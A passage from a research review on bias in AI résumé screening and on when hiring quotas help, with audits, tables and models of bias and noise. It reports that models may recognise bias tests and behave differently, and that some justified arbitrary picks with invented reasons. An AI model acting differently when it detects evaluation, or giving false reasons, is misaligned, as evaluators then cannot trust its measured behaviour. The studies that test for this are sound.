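*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used more kinds of tests on five newer or larger models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The study combined 12 invented applicant profiles with 40 names. The models rated each applicant from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applicants in groups of four.

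The hiring tests were meant to check an earlier result on charitable aid. The same models had favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. If hiring worked the same way, yes-or-no audits would mislead employers, because a quota acts on a ranking.

The reversal didn't appear in hiring, lending or medical triage, where none of 36 planned comparisons by race or gender was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the "yes" rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a base rate of 56%, and Black names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale. In rankings of four, a larger follow-up sample ruled out a penalty for Black names of more than about a twentieth of a position, while being listed first in the prompt raised a candidate by about a tenth of a position.

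When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, the already small rating advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. This was a small exploratory test, but it gives no sign that Gao and colleagues missed a bias against Black applicants by turning reasoning off.

A model might also behave better because it recognizes a test. When given one profile under four names, the models tied all four every time, and when asked what the request was for, they usually described a test of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the names among profiles of varying quality, and only 2% of the answers then mentioned a bias test. When applicants were shown one at a time, as in Gao and colleagues' audit, no answers mentioned one. The models chose "a test of fairness" much more often when a multiple-choice question offered it as an option, but they also did so for groups of applicants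 that contained no such test.

### Caste, age and disability

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four open-weight models score résumés out of 100 for 14 jobs in India. They controlled the qualifications using a method from *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), and added surnames that either do or don't signal membership of India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes. The type of surname had no significant effect on scores. *Invisible Filters* (2025) likewise found no significant effect of caste or region when four models scored transcripts of Indian job interviews.

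Individual scores could still differ sharply. After Roy and colleagues removed two qualifications from an IT résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Only Nadar is on the Scheduled Caste and Tribe list. In other cases the résumé with the listed surname scored higher, so the differences roughly cancelled out. A quota can't correct these differences, because they put people in the wrong order even within a group.

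Roy and colleagues also compared names from five ethnic groups, mostly drawn from US data. Three of the four models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29 between groups defined by ethnicity and gender. It gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Averaging across models would have hidden these differences, and an employer uses only the model it has chosen.

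The evidence on age is conflicting. Bone and colleagues found that post-training made models less likely to pick older applicants. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that nine of ten models leaned towards older workers, but it measured whether models agreed with general statements about hiring. A model can reject the claim that younger workers are better and still pass over an older applicant, so Bone and colleagues' measure is closer to what an employer needs.

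Disability has had less attention, as *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) points out. The penalty Wang and colleagues found for disabled applicants is the clearest sign that current models mark a group down. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, found no comparable problem. They added signals of age, disability and other traits to 100 invented candidates, and the changes in scores and in who made the shortlist stayed within their tolerances. But they tested a different kind of ranker, which turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely a résumé matches a job. All but one of these researchers work for ManpowerGroup, a staffing company.

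### Where the older direction appears

One of the best-known findings of bias against Black applicants comes from similar matching software. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan used three such language models to rank résumés for nine occupations, adding names that signalled Black or White men and women. Résumés with White names did significantly better in 85.1% of their tests, and résumés with Black names did so in 8.6%.

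Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, re-analysed the data to measure the differences. For each job, they took the 50 résumés that one model, GritLM, ranked highest, and compared two groups by dividing the lower selection rate by the higher one. For White and Black men, this ratio averaged 0.763 and fell below 0.8 in 55% of cases.

That average is a poor measure of the size of the markdown. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a number below 1 whichever group does worse, and chance alone makes the rates differ. Filling 50 places at random from two equally large groups would give an average ratio of about 0.81, and a ratio below 0.8 in 48% of cases. The number of significant tests is better evidence that the models favoured White names, but it doesn't show by how much.

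Small chat models can also show the older pattern of bias, giving lower scores to women and non-White candidates. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) changed the wording of job adverts and asked six models of 3 to 8 billion parameters how well each job suited a candidate. Adverts that asked for a "seamless cultural fit" or a polished style sharply lowered the scores of non-White candidates, and words like "competitive" and "dominant" lowered women's scores. The profiles stated race and gender outright, and these labels drove the effect more than anything else.

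These models are much smaller than most that Gao and colleagues tested, and an employer would rarely tell a model a candidate's race. But the result means a model's bias may vary from one job advert to the next, so an employer that audits its software on one job can't assume the same group needs a reserved place on another.

### Screening software trained for one job

Employers also buy screening software that a vendor has trained for a particular job. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4.2 million applications that one such vendor, pymetrics, processed between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and a classifier, rather than a language model, decides whether to recommend them. Each classifier learns to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's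 current staff from random players.

The software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. US regulators look for *adverse impact*, meaning an impact ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. The overall figures do not meet that definition.

But US guidance applies the test to each job separately, and pooling the jobs hides large differences between them. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact on Black applicants in 17.6% of positions, or 10.6% after correcting for the number of tests. Those 10.6% of positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The impact ratio for Black applicants ranged from 0.94 in sales to 0.65 in architecture and engineering, although the 0.65 comes from only eight positions. These disparities occurred even though pymetrics tried to remove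 bias from each classifier before using it.

Only about 40% of applicants stated their race. The gap also means something different from a gap in a name-swap audit, because different people played the games. The classifier may have underrated Black applicants, the groups may have differed in whatever the games measure, or both may be true. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict performance at work.

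A similar difficulty arises with LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters, which the company said in 2019 used prefix quotas for gender. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) ran the same searches on five consecutive days and inferred people's gender and race from their profiles. They found that minority groups were under-represented near the top of the results for many searches. LinkedIn ranks people partly by how likely they are to reply to a recruiter, so some of the shortfall may not reflect estimates of ability.

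### From selection rates to a bias factor

The results so far are differences in selection rates, while Kleinberg and Raghavan's thresholds are values of β. In their power-law model, a bias of β shrinks group B's share above any cutoff by a factor of β<sup>1+δ</sup>, so

impact ratio = β<sup>−(1+δ)</sup>

and therefore

β = (1 / impact ratio)<sup>1/(1+δ)</sup>

With δ = 1, β is one divided by the square root of the impact ratio, so a ratio of 0.8 gives a β of about 1.12. With δ = 0.5 the same ratio gives 1.16, and with δ = 2 it gives 1.08.

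The table applies the formula with δ = 1. The figures from Gao and colleagues use their rounded callback rates. For comparison, the last row comes from the field experiment that Bertrand and Mullainathan published in 2004, in which résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks from human employers.

| Scorer | Group marked down | Impact ratio | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (Gao and colleagues) | Black | 0.98 | 1.01 |
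| GLM-5.1 (Gao and colleagues) | White | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Gao and colleagues) | White | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Gao and colleagues) | men | 0.79 | 1.12 |
| pymetrics, all applications (Bommasani and colleagues) | Black | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| pymetrics, architecture and engineering (Bommasani and colleagues) | Black | 0.65 | 1.24 |
| Human employers, 2004 | Black | 0.67 | 1.22 |

None of these is close to 1.85, the threshold for a two-person shortlist with equal groups and δ = 1. Even a disparity large enough to concern a regulator falls far short of it. As an impact ratio, the threshold is about 0.29, so group B would have to pass at less than a third of group A's rate. This ratio hardly depends on the spread of talent, going from 0.28 for δ = 0.5 to 0.30 for δ = 2.

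Longer shortlists need much less bias. With equal groups and δ = 1, the rule breaks even at these values:

| Places | Break-even β | Break-even impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.85 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.82 |

With ten places, an impact ratio of 0.8 is just enough for the rule to help. But the rule changes a list only when all ten places would otherwise go to group A, and the chance of that is (1 + 0.8)<sup>−10</sup>, or about one in 360. With two places and the same impact ratio, the rule would change 31% of lists and lower their expected total value by nearly 3%. At the levels of bias in most of these audits, reserving a single place therefore does harm when the list is very short and has almost no effect when it is long.

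The conversion assumes that utilities have the same distribution in both groups. This holds in a name-swap audit, where the applications are identical apart from the names, but it may not hold in the pymetrics data, so the values of β from those data may include real differences between the groups. The conversion also assumes that the names convey group membership as clearly as real applications do. If an applicant's clubs, college or address reveal more, the markdown could be larger.

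The power law matters most because it makes the impact ratio the same at every cutoff, so an audit of a lenient yes-or-no decision also applies to the top of the pool. Under other distributions, the ratio can change with the cutoff. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and Llama-3.1-8B deducts the same amount from every White applicant. At its actual cutoff, where it passed about 42% of applicants, the impact ratio is 0.93. At a cutoff that only 1% of Black applicants pass, the same deduction would give 0.81. An employer that shortlists two people out of several hundred may see a larger disparity than these audits measured.

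A small β can also have a large effect if utilities have a ceiling. In the example with 400 places and evenly spread utilities, a β of 1.1 gave group B 162 places and group A 238, an impact ratio of 0.68. Under the power law with δ = 1, the same β gives a ratio of 0.83. But the bias in the 400-place example lowered the list's total utility by only about 1 point out of 360, so a quota could add little.

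### When the model favours group B

The rule can't correct the bias if the model overrates the group that the quota protects. Suppose the model in the eight-candidate example multiplies group B's scores by 1.7 instead of 0.3.

| Group | Latent utility | Score | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9 | 15.3 | yes |
| B | 7 | 11.9 | yes |
| A | 10 | 10 | yes |
| B | 5 | 8.5 | yes |
| A | 8 | 8 | no |
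| A | 6 | 6 | no |
| B | 2 | 3.4 | no |
| A | 3 | 3 | no |

The shortlist is worth 31, 3 less than the best possible, because the applicant worth 5 replaces the one worth 8. As with the tripled scores earlier, reserving up to three places for group B changes nothing, so the recovered share is 0. Reserving two places for group A would bring the total back to 34.

A factor of 1.7 is much larger than anything in these audits. In the example, the right four people stay on the shortlist until the factor passes 1.6. Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women, the largest gap in Gao and colleagues' audit, corresponds to a factor of about 1.12. That would lift the applicant worth 9 just above the one worth 10 and leave everyone else in place. The shortlist would still be worth 34, and a ranking scored with logarithmic weights would lose about 0.4 of its 22.7 points.

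Across many pools of applicants, though, reserving a place for group B lowers the average value of the shortlist more when the scores are mildly biased towards that group than when they are strongly biased towards it. When the scorer doubled group B's utilities, the rule changed only 4% of two-person lists. With equal groups, δ = 1 and a preference the size of Llama-3.1-8B's for Black names, both places would still go to group A 23% of the time by chance. The rule would overturn all of those correct decisions and lower the shortlist's average value by nearly 3%.

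## How well language models order candidates within a group

A quota sets how many people an employer takes from group B, and the employer uses the scores to choose which ones. Name-swap audits measure whether a model shifts a whole group's scores, but not whether it ranks the group's members in the right order.

Suppose every group B score in the eight-candidate example is below every group A score, and the employer reserves two places. The applicants worth 10 and 8 keep their places, and the other two go to whichever members of group B the model ranks highest:

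| Model's top two in group B | Shortlist total | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 7 | 34 | 1 |
| 9 and 5 | 32 | 5/7 |
| 7 and 5 | 30 | 3/7 |
| 9 and 2 | 29 | 2/7 |
| 7 and 2 | 27 | 0 |
| 5 and 2 | 25 | −2/7 |

If the model ranks the applicants in group B in the order 9, 5, 7, 2 by worth, the quota still recovers most of the loss. But if the model puts the applicants worth 5 and 2 first, the shortlist is worth 25, less than the 27 without a quota.

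Choosing two members of group B at random would give 29.5 on average, which also beats 27, but only because the pool is so small that the employer shortlists half of it. In a large pool, the model has to find one of very few people for a reserved place to help. With 100 applicants in each group, a power law with δ = 1 and a bias that shuts group B out, the average member of group B is worth 2, while the second-best member of group A is worth about 8.9. A reserved place then gains about 8.9 if it goes to the best person in group B, gains nothing if it goes to the second-best, and loses about 2.2 if it goes to the third-best.

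### Résumé pairs with a known better candidate

Testing how well a model orders candidates requires knowing which candidates are better, and hiring records rarely show this. Castleman and colleagues therefore wrote résumés for which the answer is clear. They collected 186 job adverts and used language models to list each job's required and preferred qualifications. A basic résumé had exactly the required ones. They removed one, two or three of these to make a worse candidate, and added one, two or three preferred qualifications to make a better one. The better candidate in each pair has all the other's qualifications and at least one more, so any sensible employer would prefer that candidate.

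Nine models compared the pairs, in random order, and could pick either candidate or decline to choose. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model picked the better candidate. The lower figure in each range is for résumés that Claude wrote and the higher for those that Gemini wrote. The last column gives the share of failures in which the model picked the worse candidate instead of declining.

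| Model | One difference | Two | Three | Failures that were wrong picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% | 16% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | 65% |
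| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | 6% |

Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance on the hardest pairs, but averaged over all the pairs, it picked the worse candidate only about 2% of the time. The figure was roughly 0.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 18% for Llama 3.1 8B. Eight of the nine models almost never reversed a clear order, although several often failed to identify one.

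The models were less accurate on real résumés, which the researchers took from a Reddit forum and edited to create the same kinds of differences. Accuracy on software engineering jobs fell by nine percentage points on average. It fell from 97% to 92% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 72% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B. Almost all the failures were again refusals to choose. Every model except Llama 3.1 8B picked the worse candidate in at most about 1% of these pairs.

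Accuracy also varied with the job and the prompt. When candidates differed in only one respect, the models ranked software engineers more accurately than nurse practitioners or wind turbine technicians. They were slightly better at spotting a missing degree than a missing "soft skill" such as curiosity. When Castleman and colleagues reworded the instructions by hand, Gemma's accuracy dropped from 96% to 69%, while Claude Sonnet 4's dropped only from 97% to 95%. An employer using a smaller model could therefore make its rankings less accurate by editing a prompt.

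The test is easier than real screening in that real applicants seldom differ only by an added qualification. One may have more experience and another a better degree, and the screener has to decide which matters more. Castleman and colleagues therefore treat success on their pairs as necessary but not sufficient for a good screener.

All nine models came out in 2024 or 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. Among the nine, larger and newer models generally did better, so current models probably make fewer mistakes on pairs like these. The small, cheap models in the lower half of the table may still matter, because an employer that screens thousands of applications has a reason to use them.

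### Ties

When a model declines to choose between two applicants, or gives them the same score, the employer still has to fill the reserved place. If the employer settles these cases with a coin toss, the better candidate in pairs with one difference would come first about three-quarters of the time with GPT-4o-mini and about 95% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4. Sorting software often leaves tied applicants in the order they arrived, so whoever applied first may get the place instead.

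A single reserved place can lose its benefit when the model gives the top candidates in each group the same score. Suppose again that each group has 100 applicants, with two places to fill and all of group A ranked ahead of group B. The best person in each group is worth 17.7 on average and the second-best 8.9. If the model orders both groups correctly, the rule raises the shortlist's value from 26.6 to 35.4 by replacing group A's second-best applicant with group B's best. If the model instead ties the top two in each group, the shortlist without the rule is still group A's top two, worth 26.6. With the rule, one place goes to a random member of each tied pair, worth 13.3 on average, so the total is also 26.6.

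If the ties are only in group B, the rule can do harm. A two-way tie at the top of group B still leaves a total of 31.0, but a five-way tie reduces it to 26.4, just below the total without the rule. The effect of a single reserved place therefore depends on how well the model orders candidates within group B compared with within group A.

Ties affect a long list less, because only ties at the cutoff change who gets in. With 400 places, most of the people chosen from group B are well above the cutoff.

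A tie is also informative if the employer sees it. Castleman and colleagues argue that a model should decline to choose more readily in decisions this important, because a person can then read the two applications. This is practical when one place is reserved, since a recruiter might need to read only the few applications tied at the top of group B.

### Choosing between equals

Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates who differed in race or gender. A model should decline to choose between them. On software jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 72% and Llama 3.1 8B 18%. Some models justified an arbitrary choice with an invented reason, such as better formatting when the two résumés were formatted similarly.

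When the models had to choose, they generally picked White men least often. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate of the nine models but still showed differences between groups, while GPT-5 showed almost none. For one job that required German, the differences shrank or reversed.

These preferences can also change the order within a protected group. If an employer reserves a place for Black applicants and its model scores women higher than equally qualified men, gender will affect which Black applicant gets the place. This doesn't lower the quality of the hire when the applicants are equally qualified, but when they are only nearly equal, the model could rank the weaker one first.

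### Presentation and position

A model may also respond to how an applicant describes a qualification. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote several versions of each candidate's résumé that differed in wording, structure and polish, and discarded any that changed the evidence of competence. Llama-3.1-8B scored highest on their measure of validity (0.781), but changing the presentation still reversed 29.6% of its decisions between two candidates. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 0.644, and the changes reversed 41.4% of its decisions.

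If validity here is roughly the share of correct decisions, these reversal rates suggest that most of Llama's mistakes depend on how the résumé is worded and that few are consistent misjudgements of a particular person. A model that was right 78.1% of the time, with an independent chance of error for each version, would reverse its decision on 34% of pairs, which is close to the actual rate. An employer could reduce such mistakes by scoring several rewritten versions of each résumé and averaging the results.

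The study dates from September 2026, but both of these models are small and old, and Llama-3.1-8B also picked the worse candidate more often than any other model in the earlier test. The reversal rates are a reason for caution about cheap models, but they are weak evidence about the best current ones.

The order of applications in the prompt is another irrelevant influence on the ranking. Its effect seems small in newer models, since Vohra and Ravikiran measured a shift of a tenth of a position. This could mean that one time in ten, the applicant listed first moves up one place too many. In that case, if the applicant worth 7 is listed first among group B, she would take a single reserved place from the applicant worth 9 a tenth of the time, lowering the average value of the shortlist from 33 to 32.8.

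Shuffling the applications and averaging over several rankings would remove even that error. Without shuffling, the error always favours the same people. An employer that lists applicants alphabetically, for example, would give a slight advantage to those whose names begin with A.

### What the model rewards

A model whose scores are consistent and reflect the details of each profile can still rank candidates in the wrong order if it gives weight to the wrong attributes. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, measured how much weight Gemini 2.0 Flash gave to each part of a freelancer's profile. The researchers work for Malt, a European freelancer marketplace that uses the model. They generated 10,800 web developer profiles, covering every combination of the chosen attributes, and matched each with 16 project descriptions. The model rated the chance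 of a hire from 0 to 10.

The scores behaved almost like a points system, and a simple weighted sum explained 90% of their variation. Compared with an ideal candidate, a developer lost:

- 2.25 points for too little experience
- 1.2 points for having no track record on the platform
- 0.7 points for skills far from those the client asked for
- 0.3 to 0.6 points for a daily rate above or below the client's figure
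- 0.06 points for a bachelor's degree instead of a master's

Some of these weights are questionable. A newcomer to the platform with the right skills ranks below an established freelancer with the wrong ones. A developer who asks for less than the client offered also loses points. The model's explanations linked a low rate to inexperience, although Hoffmann and colleagues point out that it could be a deliberate strategy or reflect an urgent need for work. If so, the model is marking down people who would do the same job for less money. Under these weights, a place reserved for women would tend to go to women who charge the going rate and already have good reviews.

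The penalties also varied between groups, as Wang and colleagues found for other models. The penalty for too little experience was 0.07 points smaller for men with Arabic names than for men with European names, and the penalty for having no track record was 0.07 points larger. These differences are very small compared with the penalties, so they would rarely change who ranks first within a group.

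When the model ranked profiles side by side, it gave more weight to skills and to demographic characteristics. This test was only preliminary, but it means an employer should check its software's rankings using the same method it uses in practice. Repeating the same prompt is a weak check because a model can consistently make the same mistake. When Hoffmann and colleagues ran each prompt three times, Gemini's score changed in only 2.5% of cases.

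### Résumés written with AI

Applicants use language models too, and some have better ones than others. In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models to improve résumés for two technology jobs without adding any facts. For each job, they used 50 résumés from qualified people and 50 from unqualified people. The researchers then scored the results with Resume Matcher, an open-source program that measures how closely a résumé fits a job advert.

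For a product manager job at DoorDash, rewriting by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3 raised the scores of unqualified candidates' résumés to about the same level as qualified candidates' original résumés. Cheaper models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo did not significantly improve scores on average. Rewriting a résumé a second time changed little.

A quota can correct this if everyone in group A uses a premium model and nobody in group B does. Group B's scores are then too low but still in the right order, so the quota works as it does for any other order-preserving bias. If access varies within group B, the order changes. Suppose only the applicant worth 5 in the eight-candidate example has a premium model, and its polish raises her score above those of the rest of her group. A single reserved place then goes to her, and the shortlist is worth 29 instead of 33. The quota would also tend to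 help the members of group B who need it least, since those who can pay for the best tools may well have other advantages already.

Cohen and colleagues propose that the employer rewrite every résumé and consider that version alongside the original, which gives an applicant without a good model a second "ticket". They assume that rewriting replaces an applicant's style but keeps the substance, and that the groups differ only in their access to models. Under these assumptions, they prove that the second ticket improves both accuracy and fairness for an employer that accepts as many qualified people as it can without accepting anyone unqualified. As the number of tickets grows, the outcome stops depending on which model the applicant used. The method requires no information about anyone's group, and it could correct the ranking within group B as well as the gap between groups.

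It might also produce more ties. The newer models made the résumés more alike, which could leave a scorer with fewer differences to base scores on.

A language model might be less swayed by polished writing than Resume Matcher, which is not a chat model, but Chen and Xiao's reversal rates suggest that small language models are not. A model may also favour text it wrote itself, so Castleman and colleagues used two models to write their résumés. All nine models they tested, including Claude and Gemini, were more accurate on the résumés that Gemini wrote, probably because those were easier to judge. But the same model wrote both résumés in each pair, so the test couldn't show whether Claude would prefer a résumé it wrote to an equally good one by Gemini.

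### Noise that differs between groups

Random error puts people in the wrong order within a group. It also affects how many places each group gets, as in the model of Emelianov and colleagues, where one group's scores are noisier.

For example, suppose utilities in both groups follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. Group A's scores are exact, but Group B's are noisy enough to have a standard deviation of 2. The groups are the same size, and the employer takes the top 10% of all applicants.

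| Method | Share of A chosen | Share of B chosen | Average utility, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 2.9% | 17.1% | 0.96 |
| Equal selection rates | 10% | 10% | 1.32 |
| Best use of the noisy scores | 17.1% | 2.9% | 1.43 |
| Perfect information | 10% | 10% | 1.75 |

With this much noise, group B applicants who score 4 standard deviations above the mean have an average quality of only 1. The rest of their score is luck, and lucky applicants fill most of the list. Equalizing selection rates raises quality in this model because it removes many of these lucky applicants. The improvement comes from limiting group B. Guaranteeing group B a minimum would do nothing, since it already has 85% of the places. No quota can reach 1.75, because the remaining loss comes from choosing the wrong people within group B.

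The result mostly holds for other distributions. When Emelianov and colleagues simulated a power law with δ = 2, equal rates raised average quality by up to 40% and never lowered it by more than 0.1%. They also simulated employers that shortlist on noisy scores and then learn everyone's true quality at interview. Equal rates on the shortlist helped if the employer interviewed only a few more people than it would hire. With longer shortlists, equal rates could do slight harm (up to 2%), because the employer rejects overrated candidates at interview anyway.

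An employer that knew how noisy the scores were would instead allow for the noise by moving each uncertain score towards the group's average. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021) study this kind of selector in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*. In the example, it would divide the distance between each group B score and the group's average by four. Group B then gets too few places for its share of the best applicants, even though nobody is biased against it. A quota that equalizes the rates lowers the average from 1.43 to 1.32, and Emelianov and colleagues prove a limit on how large such a loss can be.

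A language model might react strongly to details it misinterprets, or give cautious, middling scores to applicants it can't assess well. An employer can look for the difference by comparing the spread of scores in each group, without knowing anyone's true quality. If both groups have the same spread of talent, group B's scores will be more spread out than group A's if they are noisy, and less spread out if they are cautious. The order within group B is the same in both cases, because moving every score towards the average by the same proportion doesn't change anyone's rank.

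The 2021 paper also adds bias to the noise. If the scorer deducts d from everyone in group B, and the two groups' scores have standard deviations s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub>, with s<sub>B</sub> the larger, then group B gets more than its share of places exactly when the employer selects a fraction smaller than

Φ(−d / (s<sub>B</sub> − s<sub>A</sub>))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In the example, a deduction of one full standard deviation puts this cutoff at 16%. An employer that takes the top 10% would still choose 12% of group B and 8% of group A. One that takes the top 30% would choose 25% of group B and 35% of group A.

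In the second case, a quota that equalized selection rates would lower the average utility slightly, from 0.88 to 0.87. The best use of these scores would select 24% of group B and 36% of group A, so the deduction happens to be close to the right allowance for noise. A lower selection rate for group B, even one caused by bias, is therefore not enough to show that a quota would improve the list.

There is little evidence so far that language models are much noisier when judging one group than another. Castleman and colleagues found that when one candidate was truly better, the models wrongly favoured members of different races and genders at similar rates. But they used the same résumé templates for every group, so their test would not detect noise from unfamiliar schools or employers.

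### When uncertainty lowers the score

Noise and bias may also have a common cause. *Bias in Evaluation Processes* describes an evaluator who tries to keep errors small but has limited information, and who considers overestimating someone worse than underestimating them. An employer might take this view because it is more likely to notice a bad hire than a good candidate it passed over.

Mathematically, the evaluator's scores follow the distribution with the smallest expected error, subject to a minimum amount of randomness. Overestimates count c times as much as underestimates. If errors count by their square, an applicant with latent utility u gets an average score of

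u − √(γ/π) × (1 − 1/√c)

where γ increases with the amount of noise. If c is 1, the noise cancels out on average, as in the model of Emelianov and colleagues. If c is 4, the average score is too low by half of √(γ/π). An evaluator that is equally cautious about both groups but less certain about group B will therefore mark group B down. The markdown would look like prejudice in the data, and better information about group B would shrink it along with the errors in order.

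The model fits real scores fairly well. The researchers treated men's scores in the Indian engineering entrance exam, and men's citation counts, as the true distribution for everyone, then adjusted the model's noise and caution until the result resembled the women's distribution. They measured the remaining difference on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). For citations, the difference was 0.03, compared with 0.08 for a model that multiplies and shifts the scores and 0.13 for one that adds noise and a shift. For the exam, all three models did about equally well. The good fit doesn't show that the whole gap between men and women is bias, because treating the men's distribution as the truth already assumes this.

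*Bias in Evaluation Processes* also compares quotas with attempts to improve the evaluation itself, such as training interviewers to gather more information or using structured interviews to reduce undue caution. In simulations based on the exam, the best approach depended on the group sizes and the number of places. Proportional quotas, selecting equal numbers from each group, reducing noise and reducing caution were each best in some cases.

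Those simulations make quotas look better than they would with real noise. They change the distribution of group B's scores but keep every applicant at the same rank within the group, so a quota never gives a place to the wrong member of group B. If noise reordered applicants within the group, reducing the noise would have a further advantage, because a quota can't correct the order.

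## When candidates' true quality does not fit the model

The case for quotas also depends on assumptions about the candidates, each of which can fail in real hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that latent utility follows the same distribution in both groups, that a single number can express it, that a shortlist is worth the sum of its members' utilities, and that no candidate's utility depends on how the employer selects.

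### When the groups really differ

Suppose the group B applicants in the eight-candidate example are worth 7, 4, 2 and 1 instead of 9, 7, 5 and 2. The group A applicants are still worth 10, 8, 6 and 3, and group B's scores are still 0.3 times what they should be.

| Reserved places | Latent utilities on the shortlist | Total | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 8, 6, 3 | 27 | 0 |
| 1 | 10, 8, 6, 7 | 31 | 1 |
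| 2 | 10, 8, 7, 4 | 29 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 10, 7, 4, 2 | 23 | −1 |

The bias is as strong as before and group B is still half the pool, but the best number of reserved places has dropped from two to one. A quota that matches group B's share of the pool now reserves too many places, although it is still better than no quota.

Some table of minimums would still restore the ideal ranking, because that theorem holds for any distribution of utilities. But the shortcut for finding the table fails. If group B's utilities are lower, its members are not spread randomly through the ideal ranking, and they make up a smaller share of the top than of the pool.

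Groups in a candidate pool can differ in quality because of earlier schooling. Celis and colleagues note that in India fewer girls than boys attend primary school, and that many drop out to help at home or to marry. Similarly, if an industry excluded a group for decades, few members of that group will have senior experience. Group B's applicants could also be stronger on average. If members of group B expect rejection, perhaps only the strongest apply, and a quota equal to their share of the pool would then be too low.

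### Extra seats for women

Admissions to the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) show how much the right quota depends on this assumption. In 2011, women made up 23% of the candidates who sat the entrance exam but less than 10% of those admitted. In 2018, the IITs introduced "supernumerary" seats for women, so that women would fill at least 14% of the places in each subject and men would have as many places as before. A course with 100 places that usually admitted eight women would add seven seats for women, for a total of 15 women among 107 students.

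Celis and colleagues simulated this scheme with the 2009 exam scores from their main test, in which men averaged about 10 points more than women. This time they assumed that the exam understates women's ability. They raised each woman's score by about 7.6% of its distance above the lowest possible mark, −105, which makes the two averages equal. A woman with an average score gains about 10 points, and a woman with 170, roughly the mark needed for admission, gains about 21.

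With 10,000 seats and no quota, women got about 10% of the seats. Under an ordinary quota, women replace the lowest-scoring men. Quotas between 11% and 19.4% raised the average corrected score of the admitted students, and a quota of 15% raised it most. Women were about 25% of the candidates, so a proportional quota would have lowered the average.

The best quota is below women's share of the pool because the correction equalizes the averages but not the spread. The standard deviation was 51.80 points for men and 39.27 for women, and the correction raises the women's figure only to about 42. When two groups have the same average, the one with the wider spread has more people at the extreme top, which matters here because there are only 10,000 seats, enough for fewer than 3% of these candidates.

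The extra seats always lowered the average, but this is a harsh way to judge them. A woman in an extra seat displaces nobody, so she lowers the average unless she is better than the typical student, even if she is better than the last man admitted. Celis and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme was not designed to maximize the average.

All these results depend on the 7.6% correction, which is assumed, not measured. With no correction, every woman admitted through the quota would replace a man with a higher true score, and any quota above 10% would lower the average. If the correction also stretched the women's scores to match the men's spread, the two distributions would be nearly the same, and the best quota would be close to 25%. An institute can use the simulation to choose a quota only after deciding how far the exam understates women's true scores.

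### Two explanations for the same scores

Scores alone cannot show whether a gap reflects a real difference in quality or a mistake in measuring it. Take the earlier pool of 1,000 applicants in each group, with 400 places to fill. Suppose group A's scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and group B's between 0 and 0.8. Without a quota, group B gets 111 places. The value of the list depends on why group B's scores are lower:

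| Explanation for the gap | Value without a quota | Value with half the places for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, with β = 1.25 | 352 | 360 |
| A real difference | 331 | 324 |

The possible gain of 8 is about as large as the possible loss of 7. If the gap is partly real and partly bias, the quota neither helps nor hurts overall when bias accounts for a little under half of the gap.

A name-swap audit misses bias that is already in the application. If an exam or a former employer understated someone's ability, the lower mark stays the same when the name changes. Later performance is more direct evidence of such bias. If women admitted with a given score do better than men with the same score, the score understated the women's ability. But this test needs a measure of performance that is free of the same bias.

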